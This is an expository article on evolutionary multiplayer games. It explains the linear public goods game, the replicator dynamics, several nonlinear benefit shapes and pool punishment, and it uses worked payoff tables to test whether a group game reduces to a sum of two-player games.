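# Nonlinear payoffs and higher-order interactions in evolutionary multiplayer games, with pool punishment as a case

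## How do strategies spread when games are played in groups?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the field its modern form in 1973, in work on why animal contests often stay ritualised. Each player in these models follows a fixed strategy, without reasoning, and receives a payoff. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation.

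The best-known models have individuals interact in pairs, but people and animals often hunt, build shelter and defend territory in larger groups. In a multiplayer game, a player's payoff depends on everyone in the group, and the effect of one member can depend on who else is present. Pool punishment, in which players pay in advance into a common fund that fines free-riders, is a standard example. In the underlying game, without punishment, each member's effect does not depend on who else is present, so it is the natural place to begin.

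### The linear public goods game

In a group of k+1 players, each player has k co-players. Every member chooses whether to pay an amount c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, and all k+1 members then share it equally, whether or not they paid. Players who pay are cooperators (C), and the rest are defectors (D).

Let k=4, r=3 and c=1. A contribution of 1 becomes 3, which is split equally among the five members, so the contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4, whatever the others do. Yet each member gains 2 if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does.

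*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a typical experiment in which people play this game with real money. Six strangers receive ten dollars each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put in the pool. If all six contributed everything, each would earn thirty dollars, but each dollar invested returns only fifty cents to its investor. Many people contribute anyway, but over repeated rounds the contributions decline and eventually stop.

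(Some authors use a slightly different rule, under which a contribution benefits only the other k players. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, prefer it because the dilemma then holds for every r above 1. Under the rule used here, it holds only while r is below k+1.)

A player's payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and the group composition, meaning how many of the k co-players use each strategy. In the example, if j co-players contribute, a defector earns 0.6j and a cooperator earns 0.6(j+1) − 1 = 0.6j − 0.4.

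| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to C | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff to D | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gain from switching, D to C | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The bottom row shows the gain from switching, which is what a player gains by changing from one strategy to another while the co-players keep theirs. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) bases its whole analysis of two-strategy group games on this quantity. In the linear game, the gain equals rc/(k+1) − c for every group composition, so the row is flat. With nonlinear payoffs, the gain can rise, fall or change sign along the row, and most of the distinctive features of group games follow from how it varies.

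A cooperator who switches to defection gains only 0.4, because the pool shrinks as well. This gain is smaller than the payoff difference between defectors and cooperators in the same group, which is the full c, here 1. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, point out that defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group, since all receive the same share and only the cooperators contribute.

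The number of possible group compositions grows with the number of strategies. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) count the ways a player's k co-players can be divided among n strategies. This is the same as putting k identical balls into n boxes, which can be done in (k+n−1)!/[(n−1)! k!] ways. With k=4, there are 5 compositions for two strategies and 15 for three. A five-player game with three strategies therefore needs a payoff table of 3 × 15 = 45 entries, compared with 9 for a two-player game with three strategies.

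### From group payoffs to average payoffs

A strategy's success depends on the groups its users typically land in. The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random from the population as a whole. (The alternative is a structured population, in which players meet only their neighbours on a network.) Suppose the population is very large and a fraction x of it cooperates. Each co-player is then a cooperator with probability x, independently of the rest, and the chance of meeting exactly j cooperators among k co-players follows the binomial formula:

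P(j) = [k!/(j!(k−j)!)] × x^j × (1−x)^(k−j)

If half the population cooperates, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 contributing co-players are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Weighting each column of the payoff table by these chances gives average payoffs of 0.8 for cooperators and 1.2 for defectors.

With three strategies the same reasoning leads to the multinomial formula. Let O stand for a pool punisher, a player who contributes and also pays towards the fund for fines, and let x_C, x_D and x_O be the population shares. The chance that a player's co-players consist of k_C cooperators, k_D defectors and k_O punishers is

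P(k_C, k_D, k_O) = [k!/(k_C! k_D! k_O!)] × x_C^k_C × x_D^k_D × x_O^k_O

In a population of 50% cooperators (C), 30% defectors (D) and 20% punishers (O), for instance, the chance that four co-players include two cooperators, one defector and one punisher is 12 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 18%. The chance that they include no punisher is 0.8^4, or about 41%, which matters wherever one punisher is enough to change a defector's payoff.

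In the linear game, the average payoff can be calculated from the average number of contributors, because every additional contributor adds the same amount. A player has 4x contributing co-players on average, each worth 0.6, so a defector earns 2.4x on average and a cooperator 2.4x − 0.4. If the payoff curves or jumps as the composition changes, the average number of contributors no longer determines the average payoff, and one has to sum over all the compositions.

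### The replicator equation

The standard rule for turning average payoffs into evolution is the replicator equation. Write x_i for the share of strategy i, π_i for its average payoff and π̄ for the average payoff in the whole population. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

A strategy grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. Adding the same amount to everybody's payoff therefore changes nothing. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term for the arrival of new strategies.

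With only C and D, and x for the share of cooperators, the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1−x)(π_C − π_D)

The last factor is the gain from switching, averaged over all the groups a player might land in. In the linear game every entry in that average is the same, so no averaging is needed:

dx/dt = x(1−x)[rc/(k+1) − c]

The factor x(1−x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so the sign of the bracket determines whether cooperation grows or declines. If r is below k+1, cooperation declines from any starting point and D takes over. If r is above k+1, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so the dilemma disappears and C takes over. The threshold k+1 is the group size, so larger groups need a more productive public good for cooperation to spread.

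In the running example, the bracket is −0.4. A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 1% after about 23 units of time. The average payoff is 2x, so it falls from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period. Selection lowers nearly everyone's payoff here because it depends on how individuals' payoffs compare with one another, regardless of the total.

The replicator equation can be derived from a model of imitation. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, considers a finite population of M individuals. At each step, a randomly chosen individual compares its latest payoff with another's. If the other's payoff is higher, the first individual copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As M grows, chance fluctuations average out and the process approaches the replicator equation, for both two-player and group games.

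The result depends on that proportionality. Many simulations instead use the Fermi rule, under which the probability of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference. Fontanari shows that such a rule does not, in general, lead to the replicator equation. Sigmund and colleagues note that it does so approximately when payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom, because an S-shaped curve is close to a straight line over small differences. At the other extreme, where individuals always copy anyone who is doing better, a different equation results.

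Finite populations also differ in that, without a source of new strategies, imitation ends with everyone playing the same strategy, which is then said to have reached fixation. Which strategy does so partly depends on chance. A single newcomer whose payoff equals everyone else's still reaches fixation with probability 1/M, so selection is usually said to favour a strategy if a lone user of it takes over with probability greater than 1/M.

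### Invasion, stability and persistence

A population is at a rest point when no strategy's share is changing. A population in which everyone plays the same strategy is always at a rest point, because no other strategy is present to spread. A mixture is a rest point if all the strategies in it earn the same payoff. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after any small disturbance, and unstable if some small disturbance grows.

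The stability of a uniform population depends on what happens when a few individuals play another strategy. If they earn more than the residents, their share grows and they invade. In a well-mixed population, a rare newcomer's k co-players are almost always all residents, so a single column of the payoff table is enough to check this. A defector among four cooperators earns 2.4, while a cooperator among four cooperators earns 2.0, so defectors invade. A cooperator among four defectors earns −0.4, while resident defectors, who nearly all play in groups with no cooperator, earn 0, so cooperators do not invade. All-D is therefore stable and all-C is not.

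Peña and colleagues prove the general version for two strategies. When the gains from switching to C are listed by number of contributing co-players, from none to k, all-D is stable exactly when the first non-zero gain is negative, and all-C exactly when the last non-zero gain is positive. The dynamics between all-D and all-C depend on the gains in between. In the linear game all the gains are equal, so there is no mixed rest point, and all-D and all-C cannot both be stable. Other games allow both to be stable, and then the starting shares of the two strategies determine the outcome. The set of starting points that lead to a given stable state is called its basin of attraction.

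From here on, saying that a strategy "persists" means that it is not driven to zero in the long run. It can persist as the only strategy in a stable population, as part of a stable mixture, or in a cycle where it repeatedly becomes rare and recovers, without the population ever settling.

Strategies can also cycle. Hauert and colleagues show this by adding a third strategy to the public goods game, the loner, who stays out and collects a fixed income. With groups of up to five, r=3, c=1 and a loner's income of 1, the population cycles indefinitely. When most players cooperate, defection gives the highest payoff. When most defect, staying out is better. When most stay out, the few remaining players form small groups. In a group of two, the factor of 3 exceeds the group size, so contributing raises a player's own payoff and cooperators return. Each strategy gives way to the next, as in rock-paper-scissors,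 a pattern known as cyclic dominance. All three persist, but over a full cycle none earns more on average than the loner's income.

This kind of persistence is more fragile in a finite population than in the equation, which assumes an infinite population where a strategy can recover from a tiny share. In a finite population, the last user of a strategy may switch during a low phase, and the strategy then returns only if individuals sometimes try strategies they have not seen others use. Sigmund and colleagues include such random exploration in their models for finite populations.

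### Free-riding on enforcement

Defectors free-ride on the public good. A group can fine them, but someone has to pay for enforcement. Enforcement is itself a public good, because if the threat of a fine makes people contribute, everyone in the group benefits, including those who didn't pay for enforcement. A player who contributes to the public good but not to punishing defectors is a second-order free-rider.

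When pool punishers (O) are added to the game, cooperators (C) become second-order free-riders. Both contribute c and receive the same share of the pool, and neither is fined, but punishers also pay a fee, α. A punisher who switches to C therefore gains α in every group composition, just as a cooperator who switches to defection (D) gains 0.4 in the game without fines. So C invades a population made up only of O, and once the punishers have gone, D invades C. Sigmund and colleagues recall the game theorist Andrew Colman's quip that researchers seemed to have replaced the problem of explaining cooperation with the problem of explaining punishment.

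## Why can a payoff depend nonlinearly on who is in the group?

The linear game assumes that doubling the number of contributors doubles the amount of the public good, and that doubling the amount doubles its value to each member. Either assumption can fail. If there are only enough contributors to build half a bridge, nobody can cross it, and someone who has already eaten nine fish values the tenth less than the first.

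To compare the possibilities, let B(m) be the benefit each member receives when m members contribute. A defector with j contributing co-players receives B(j). A cooperator in the same position receives B(j+1) − c, because the cooperator's own contribution counts too. The gain from switching to C is therefore

B(j+1) − B(j) − c

One more contributor adds B(j+1) − B(j) to each member's benefit. We call this difference a step. In the linear game every step is rc/(k+1), or 0.6 in the running example. The benefit is nonlinear when the steps differ. The tables below keep k=4 and c=1, and in each table every member gets a benefit of 3 or very nearly 3 when everyone contributes. The tables differ in how the benefit gets from 0 to that level as the number of contributors grows.

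### Thresholds and single volunteers

Some goods require a minimum number of contributors, M, and gain nothing from any beyond that:

B(m) = 0 if m < M, and B(m) = b if m ≥ M

The table shows the payoffs for b=3, with a threshold of three contributors and with a threshold of one.

| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M=3: payoff to C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
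| M=3: payoff to D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| M=3: gain from switching, D to C | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| M=1: payoff to C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M=1: payoff to D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| M=1: gain from switching, D to C | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With M=3, a contribution changes the benefit only when exactly two co-players contribute. It then adds 3 to everyone's benefit, five times the linear step. If fewer co-players contribute, the group still falls short, and if more do, it would have succeeded anyway.

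With M=1, one volunteer is enough. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, give the example of prairie dogs, where further callers add little if one alarm call alerts the colony to a predator. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, because each player would rather leave the job to someone else but would do it if nobody else did. Pool punishment has the same form if one punisher is enough to have every defector fined.

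A threshold can also combine with a linear return. *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011) reviews a version in which the group gets nothing below M contributors and the usual linear benefit from M upwards. With M=3, the steps are 0, 0, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The third step is 1.8 because it includes 0.6 from the third contribution and 1.2 from the first two, which the group receives only once the threshold is met.

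### Synergy and discounting

The steps can also change gradually. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, make each further contribution worth w times the previous one:

B(m) = [rc/(k+1)] × (1 + w + w² + … + w^(m−1))

Here r is the multiplication factor for the first contribution. If w=1, the game is linear. If w is below 1, later contributions are worth less (discounting), and if w is above 1, they are worth more (synergy). Unlike in economics, discounting here does not involve delay.

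The table compares w=2, starting from r=0.5, with w=0.5, starting from r=8. The steps rise from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 in the first case and fall through the same values in the second, so they add up to 3.1 in both cases when everyone contributes.

| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy (w=2): payoff to C | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Synergy (w=2): payoff to D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
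| Synergy (w=2): gain, D to C | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Discounting (w=0.5): payoff to C | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Discounting (w=0.5): payoff to D | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Discounting (w=0.5): gain, D to C | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Under synergy, contributing pays only if all four co-players already contribute. Under discounting, it pays only if none of them does.

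Hauert, Michor and colleagues take their motivation from biochemistry. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food. The first producer's food may keep the group alive, while later producers feed cells that are nearly saturated. In other reactions, the rate rises more than proportionally with the amount of enzyme, so later producers add more than earlier ones. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) credits Hauert's group with bringing these two effects, called discounting and synergy, into the public goods game, though Archetti and Scheuring point out that Motro had analysed both in general form in 1991.

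*Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) combines both effects in one model, in which a group plays a discounting game with probability p and a synergistic one otherwise. If the two games in the table were equally likely, the expected steps would be 0.85, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.85, so the first and last contributors would add the most. In the paper's model, p rises as cooperation spreads in the population, so a player's payoff also depends on people outside the group.

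Defectors can also compete with one another for the benefit. Hauert, Michor and colleagues model this by having each additional defector multiply the other defectors' payoffs by a factor u below 1. With discounting as in the table and u=0.5, a defector whose co-players are one contributor and three defectors gets 1.6 × 0.5³ = 0.2 instead of 1.6.

### S-shaped benefits

Returns may increase at first and diminish later. Archetti and Scheuring describe this with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

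A(m) = 1/[1 + e^(s(h−m))]

B(m) = b × [A(m) − A(0)]/[A(k+1) − A(0)]

The number h marks the point where the curve is steepest, and s sets how steep it is there. The second line rescales the curve so that it runs from 0 with no contributors to b with k+1. For b=3, h=2.5 and s=2, the payoffs, rounded to one decimal, are:

| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
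| Payoff to C | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Payoff to D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Gain from switching, D to C | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The third contributor adds 1.4 to everyone's benefit, while the first and the fifth add 0.1 each. As s grows, the payoffs approach those of the threshold game with M=3. Each contributor's addition approaches 0.6, as in the linear game, when s shrinks towards zero. Returns are mainly increasing when h is near the full group size and mainly diminishing when it is near zero. The formula therefore covers most of the shapes described so far, which makes it useful for fitting data.

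Enzymes again provide a physical reason for the shape of the payoff curve. Archetti and Scheuring note that reaction speed usually levels off as enzyme concentration rises. If the enzyme has several subunits whose active sites reinforce one another, the speed also rises slowly at first, so the curve is S-shaped.

### A multiplication factor that depends on the contributors

Economists speak of economies of scale when larger projects return more per unit invested. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, build this into the public goods game by letting the multiplication factor itself depend on m:

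B(m) = r(m) × mc/(k+1)

r(m) = r_1 + [(m−1)/k] × (r_full − r_1)

The factor changes in a straight line from r_1, with a single contributor, to r_full, when everyone contributes. With r_1=1 and r_full=3:

| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor if the player contributes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Payoff to C | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Payoff to D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
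| Gain from switching, D to C | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the last column the factor is 3, as in the linear game, but the fifth contributor breaks even instead of losing 0.4. The contribution still returns 0.6 to its contributor, but it also raises the factor on the other four contributions from 2.5 to 3, which gives the contributor another 0.4.

The steps in this model grow by a constant amount, here 0.2, whereas under synergy they grow by a constant ratio. If the factor falls with m, the steps shrink by a constant amount and can become negative. With r_1=5 and r_full=1, the benefits for one to five contributors are 1, 1.6, 1.8, 1.6 and 1, so the fourth and fifth contributors each make everyone worse off. Archetti and Scheuring mention enzyme overproduction as a possible real case.

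In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow r(m) to be any function. Their five-player examples include a straight line, an exponential curve and a jump. In the jump example, the factor is 1.1 unless all five players contribute, so contributions still produce a return when some players don't contribute, unlike in the threshold game above.

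This general form is a common notation for all the shapes in this section. Any benefit that is zero when no one contributes can be written this way by setting r(m) = (k+1)B(m)/(mc). For example, the threshold game with M=3 and b=3 has factors of 0, 0, 5, 3.75 and 3.

### Nonlinear costs

So far every contributor has had the same cost c. But some jobs have a fixed total cost, which the contributors share. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and if both shovel, each does half the work. Peña and colleagues therefore write separate sequences for benefits and costs. The gain from switching is then the step minus a contributor's cost when j others contribute. If the contributors share a total cost c equally, each one's cost is c/(j+1).

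| Contributing co-players (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a contributor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gain, linear benefit (steps of 0.6) | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gain, one volunteer enough (b=3) | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

In the middle row, the benefit is linear, yet the gain from switching changes sign. So a varying gain does not by itself show that the benefit is nonlinear. We can tell whether the nonlinearity comes from the benefit or the costs from defectors' payoffs, because defectors receive the benefit but bear no cost. If their payoffs rise linearly with the number of contributors, the nonlinearity is in the costs.

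Refunds also make costs nonlinear. Peña and colleagues discuss threshold games from economics in which contributors pay only if the group reaches the threshold. With M=3, b=3 and c=1, the gains become 0, 0, 2, −1 and −1. The refund removes the risk of paying towards a project that fails, but players are still tempted to let others pay for one that succeeds.

### What have researchers measured?

Archetti and Scheuring state that they know of no report of a linear public good outside artificial experiments, and Hauert and McAvoy repeat the point. But the lack of reports may only mean that few people have measured the benefit curve. For cooperative hunting, a standard example, Archetti and Scheuring cite field studies but give no benefit curve from any of them.

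The most direct measurement comes from mouse pancreatic tumour cells. In *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori studied cells that produce IGF-II, a growth factor that diffuses to neighbouring cells, and cells that lack the gene for it. They grew the non-producers alone with different amounts of added IGF-II, and growth was an S-shaped function of the concentration. Because these cells had no production cost, the curve describes only the benefit. At high concentrations the non-producers also outgrew pure cultures of producers, which indicates that production is costly.

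The same team then grew the two types together for five days, from different starting mixtures. When the medium contained little serum (a supplement with growth factors of its own), the producers' share rose at intermediate frequencies but fell when they were rare or very common. A linear benefit with a constant cost does not easily explain this, because the gain from switching would then have the same sign in every mixture. Benefits whose steps only rise or only fall with each added producer do not fit well either, since they allow the average gain to change sign at most once, while an S-shaped benefit allows two changes.

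Kimmel and colleagues later reanalysed these experiments by fitting a model with S-shaped growth to the data. With 5% serum, their median estimates imply that producers have the advantage when they make up between about 24% and 78% of the population. Nobody had measured how many cells share the growth factor, so Kimmel and colleagues assumed group sizes from 4 to 40, and their estimates depend on that assumption. Because the model also assumed an S-shape, a good fit shows that an S-shape can explain the data, but it does not formally test whether an S-shape explains them better than a straight line.

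Yeast, the other much-studied case, secretes invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into glucose. About 99% of the glucose diffuses away from the cell that made it. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* argues against the usual assumption that each unit of a resource brings one unit of benefit, because yeast cells use glucose less efficiently at high local concentrations, which points to diminishing returns. This nonlinearity comes from how the cells use glucose, so it would remain even if the amount of glucose were proportional to the number of producers.

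Competition between producers and non-producers is less informative about the shape. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* points out that producers keep about 1% of their glucose, and that this gives them a substantial growth advantage when they are rare and sucrose is the only food. The formulas above assume that both types receive the same benefit, which is not the case here. An advantage for rare producers may therefore come from this private share as well as from nonlinearity in the shared benefit.

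### When is a straight line good enough?

*Why humans might help strangers* notes that most theoretical and laboratory studies of human cooperation assume linear benefits. This assumption is often exactly right in the laboratory, because the experimenter pays the participants according to a linear rule.

Elsewhere, linear payoffs are attractive mainly because they are simple. A linear benefit requires one number, r, while an arbitrary benefit curve for five players requires five, and there is rarely enough field data to estimate that many. The linear game is also easier to solve. With nonlinear payoffs, finding the mixtures in which C and D earn the same can mean solving a polynomial of degree k, and Peña and colleagues note that there is generally no formula for the solutions in groups of more than five.

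A line can also be a good approximation when contributions are too small to move the group far along the curve, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If the steepness s in the S-shaped example falls from 2 to 0.5, the steps range only from 0.53 to 0.67, and every gain from switching is within about 0.07 of the linear game's −0.4.

However, how well a straight line approximates the payoff depends on the combined size of the contributions. With w=0.99, each contribution is worth 1% less than the one before. In a group of five, the last is still worth 96% of the first, so a straight line fits well. In a group of 100, the last is worth only 37% of the first. A straight line fits even worse when there is a sharp threshold, because a single contribution, however small, can take the group over it.

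## When can a group game be replaced by a sum of two-player games?

In the linear game, a player in a group of five earns exactly as much as they would from four separate two-player games, one with each co-player. The theory of two-player games is therefore sufficient to analyze the linear game in a well-mixed population. None of the nonlinear games above has this property, as one can check with a short calculation on the payoff table.

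### The exact criterion

Suppose a player uses strategy i, and k_j of the k co-players use strategy j. In what Wang and colleagues call a linear system, the payoff has the form

payoff to i = Σ_j b_ij k_j + c_i

Here b_ij is what each co-player using strategy j adds, and c_i is what the player gets whoever the co-players are. (The subscript distinguishes c_i from the contribution c.) The numbers k_j add up to k, so c_i is the same as Σ_j k_j (c_i/k). Substituting this gives

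payoff to i = Σ_j k_j (b_ij + c_i/k)

This is the total from k two-player games in which strategy i earns b_ij + c_i/k against strategy j. Conversely, the total from any k two-player games is a sum of this kind. So a group game is additive, meaning that it equals a set of two-player games, exactly when each strategy's payoff is linear in the numbers of co-players using each strategy.

In the running example (k=4, r=3, c=1), each contributing co-player adds 0.6 to a player's payoff and each defector adds nothing. A cooperator also has a fixed term of −0.4, which comes to −0.1 in each of four games. The two-player game is therefore:

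| Payoff per game | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 |

In each two-player game, a cooperator gives the other player 0.6 at a net cost of 0.1, so it gets 0.5 against another cooperator and −0.1 against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A cooperator with three cooperating co-players and one defector gets a total of 3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, the same as in the group game.

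Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, derive the same reduction, but they average over the two-player games instead of adding them, so their entries are k times as large. They remark that the resulting table is not that of a two-player public goods game. This is true only if the contribution is fixed at 1. With a contribution of 0.7 and a multiplication factor of 12/7, a two-player public goods game gives exactly the four payoffs above.

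Other parts of game theory use other names for this idea. *Graphical Games and Decomposition* (2020) uses the term "pairwise-separable". *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) defines a pairwise game as one in which a player's payoff is the sum of a term for the player alone and one term for each neighbour, where the neighbour terms may differ from pair to pair. In the games here, all users of a strategy are interchangeable, so one small payoff table covers every pair.

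An additive game need not have a constant gain from switching. Someone who plays a separate snowdrift game with each of four co-players gains more from shovelling when fewer of them shovel, yet their total payoff is still a sum of two-player payoffs. The two properties are easy to confuse because Hauert and McAvoy introduce additive games as the group version of two-player games with equal gains from switching, and in the linear game the gain is constant.

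### Testing a payoff table

The criterion leads to a simple test. Take one row of the payoff table, turn the co-players from one type into another one at a time, and note how much the payoff changes at each step. If the game is additive, all these increments are equal. Here are some of the games from the previous section, with the number of contributing co-players going from 0 to 4:

| Row of the payoff table | Payoffs | Increments |
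|---|---|---|
| Linear game, D | 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Threshold of three, D | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |
| One volunteer enough, C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One volunteer enough, D | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Factor rising from 1 to 3, D | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

A group game is additive only if every row of its payoff table can be written as a sum of payoffs from two-player games. In the one-volunteer game, the cooperators' row meets this condition because their payoff never changes, but the defectors' row does not, so the game isn't additive.

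The last game is not a sum of two-player games either, because its increments grow. Since they grow by the same amount each time, 0.2, it is a sum of three-player games. Each contributing co-player adds 0.2, and each pair of contributing co-players adds another 0.2, so four contributing co-players add 4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.0. Chalub and Souza note that one can define reduction to any smaller number of players in this way. *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games* likewise treats reducibility as breaking a game down into interactions with fewer players.

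With three strategies, one has to check two kinds of replacement, such as defectors turning into cooperators and defectors turning into punishers. Each must have the same effect on a player's payoff whatever the remaining co-players do. This condition is demanding because the 9 entries of a two-player table must generate all 45 payoffs of a five-player game, or all 165 payoffs of a ten-player game.

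### When one co-player is enough

Suppose a player receives β if at least one of four co-players has brought a key to a shared hut. With zero to four keys, the payoffs are 0, β, β, β and β. The increments are β, 0, 0 and 0, because one key is enough to open the door. In pool punishment, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a defector's fine follows the same pattern with a minus sign. If each punisher instead fined every defector separately, the fines would be additive, and each punisher would reduce a defector's payoff by another β.

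To see what the two-player description misses, let z_j be 1 if co-player j has a key and 0 if not. The payoff is

β[1 − (1−z_1)(1−z_2)(1−z_3)(1−z_4)]

because the product equals 1 only when nobody has a key. With just two co-players, multiplying out gives β(z_1 + z_2 − z_1z_2). If both have keys, the first two terms add up to 2β and the third takes the surplus β away again. That third term is a joint effect of two co-players on the player. With four co-players there are four single terms of +β, six pair terms of −β, four triple terms of +β and one quadruple term of −β. If all four have keys, the total is 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 times β, as it should be.

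One can read these coefficients off the payoff table by taking differences repeatedly:

| Row | Entries |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | 0, β, β, β, β |
| Increments | β, 0, 0, 0 |
| Differences between increments | −β, 0, 0 |
| Next differences | β, 0 |
| Last difference | −β |

The first entries of the lower four rows are the coefficients of the single, pair, triple and quadruple terms. In an additive game, every entry below the row of increments would be zero.

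Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* that rewriting the same payoff cannot remove the joint terms. They first subtract the payoff with z_1 switched off from the payoff with z_1 switched on, which cancels every term that doesn't involve z_1. Repeating this for the other three co-players in turn removes every term that leaves out at least one of the four. In the key example, −β remains, so any exact formula in these variables must contain a part that depends on all four co-players jointly.

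The lower-order terms are less fundamental because, as Rommens and colleagues note, they can change if one relabels the states. If y_j is 1 when co-player j has forgotten the key and 0 otherwise, the payoff becomes β(1 − y_1y_2y_3y_4), which has no single, pair or triple terms. The six negative pair interactions therefore depend on treating "no key" as the baseline, but the rule involves all four co-players at once under either labeling.

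We also cannot tell much about a rule's order from how simple it is. Rommens and colleagues give the example of parity, where the result depends on whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. This rule can be stated in a few words for any number of inputs, but no sum of lower-order terms reproduces it. Similarly, the key rule needs only one number, β, but a two-player table cannot express it.

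### What happens in random groups?

One might hope that averaging over many groups would smooth the difference away. If a share x of a large well-mixed population carries keys, the chance that none of four co-players has one is (1−x)^4, so the average payoff is

β[1 − (1−x)^4] = β(4x − 6x² + 4x³ − x⁴)

The coefficients are the signed numbers of single, pair, triple and quadruple terms. A sum of two-player games would give a straight line in x. The bottom row of the next table shows how much each key holder would have to contribute for such a sum to give the right average, if a player without key holders gets nothing.

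| Share with keys (x) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of key holders among four co-players | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average payoff, in units of β | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect needed per key holder, in units of β | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

When keys are rare, a key holder is usually the only one in the group and is worth nearly β. When everyone has a key, each holder is worth β/4. A constant effect can be right for at most one of these values of x. Adding a fixed amount to the payoff would allow a match at two values, because a straight line can cross this curve twice.

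### What does "higher-order" mean?

*What are higher-order networks?* (Bick, Gross and colleagues, 2021) lists "supra-dyadic", "nonpairwise" and "simplicial" among the names for interactions beyond pairs. "Higher-order" is the most common, and writers on games use it for at least three things: groups of more than two players, payoffs that are not additive, and payoffs that depend on the neighbours of a player's neighbours. These often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others.

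| Game | More than two players | Non-additive payoffs | Depends on neighbours' neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma on a network | No | No | No |
| Linear public goods game, well-mixed | Yes | No | No |
| Linear public goods game on a network | Yes | No | Yes |
| One volunteer enough, well-mixed | Yes | Yes | No |

The third row needs some explanation. In the network model of Wang and colleagues, each player organises a game with all neighbours and also joins the games that those neighbours organise, so players affect others two steps away. Wang and colleagues call this a higher-order interaction and say it is not simply a superposition of pairwise ones. For the linear game this seems too strong, because each contributor within two steps still adds a fixed amount to a player's payoff. The real complication, which Hauert and McAvoy mention, is that the members of a group in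 a structured population may not all be able to meet in pairs. Two neighbours of the organiser can share a game without being linked. The linear game is still a sum of two-player games, but some of those games are between players who aren't linked.

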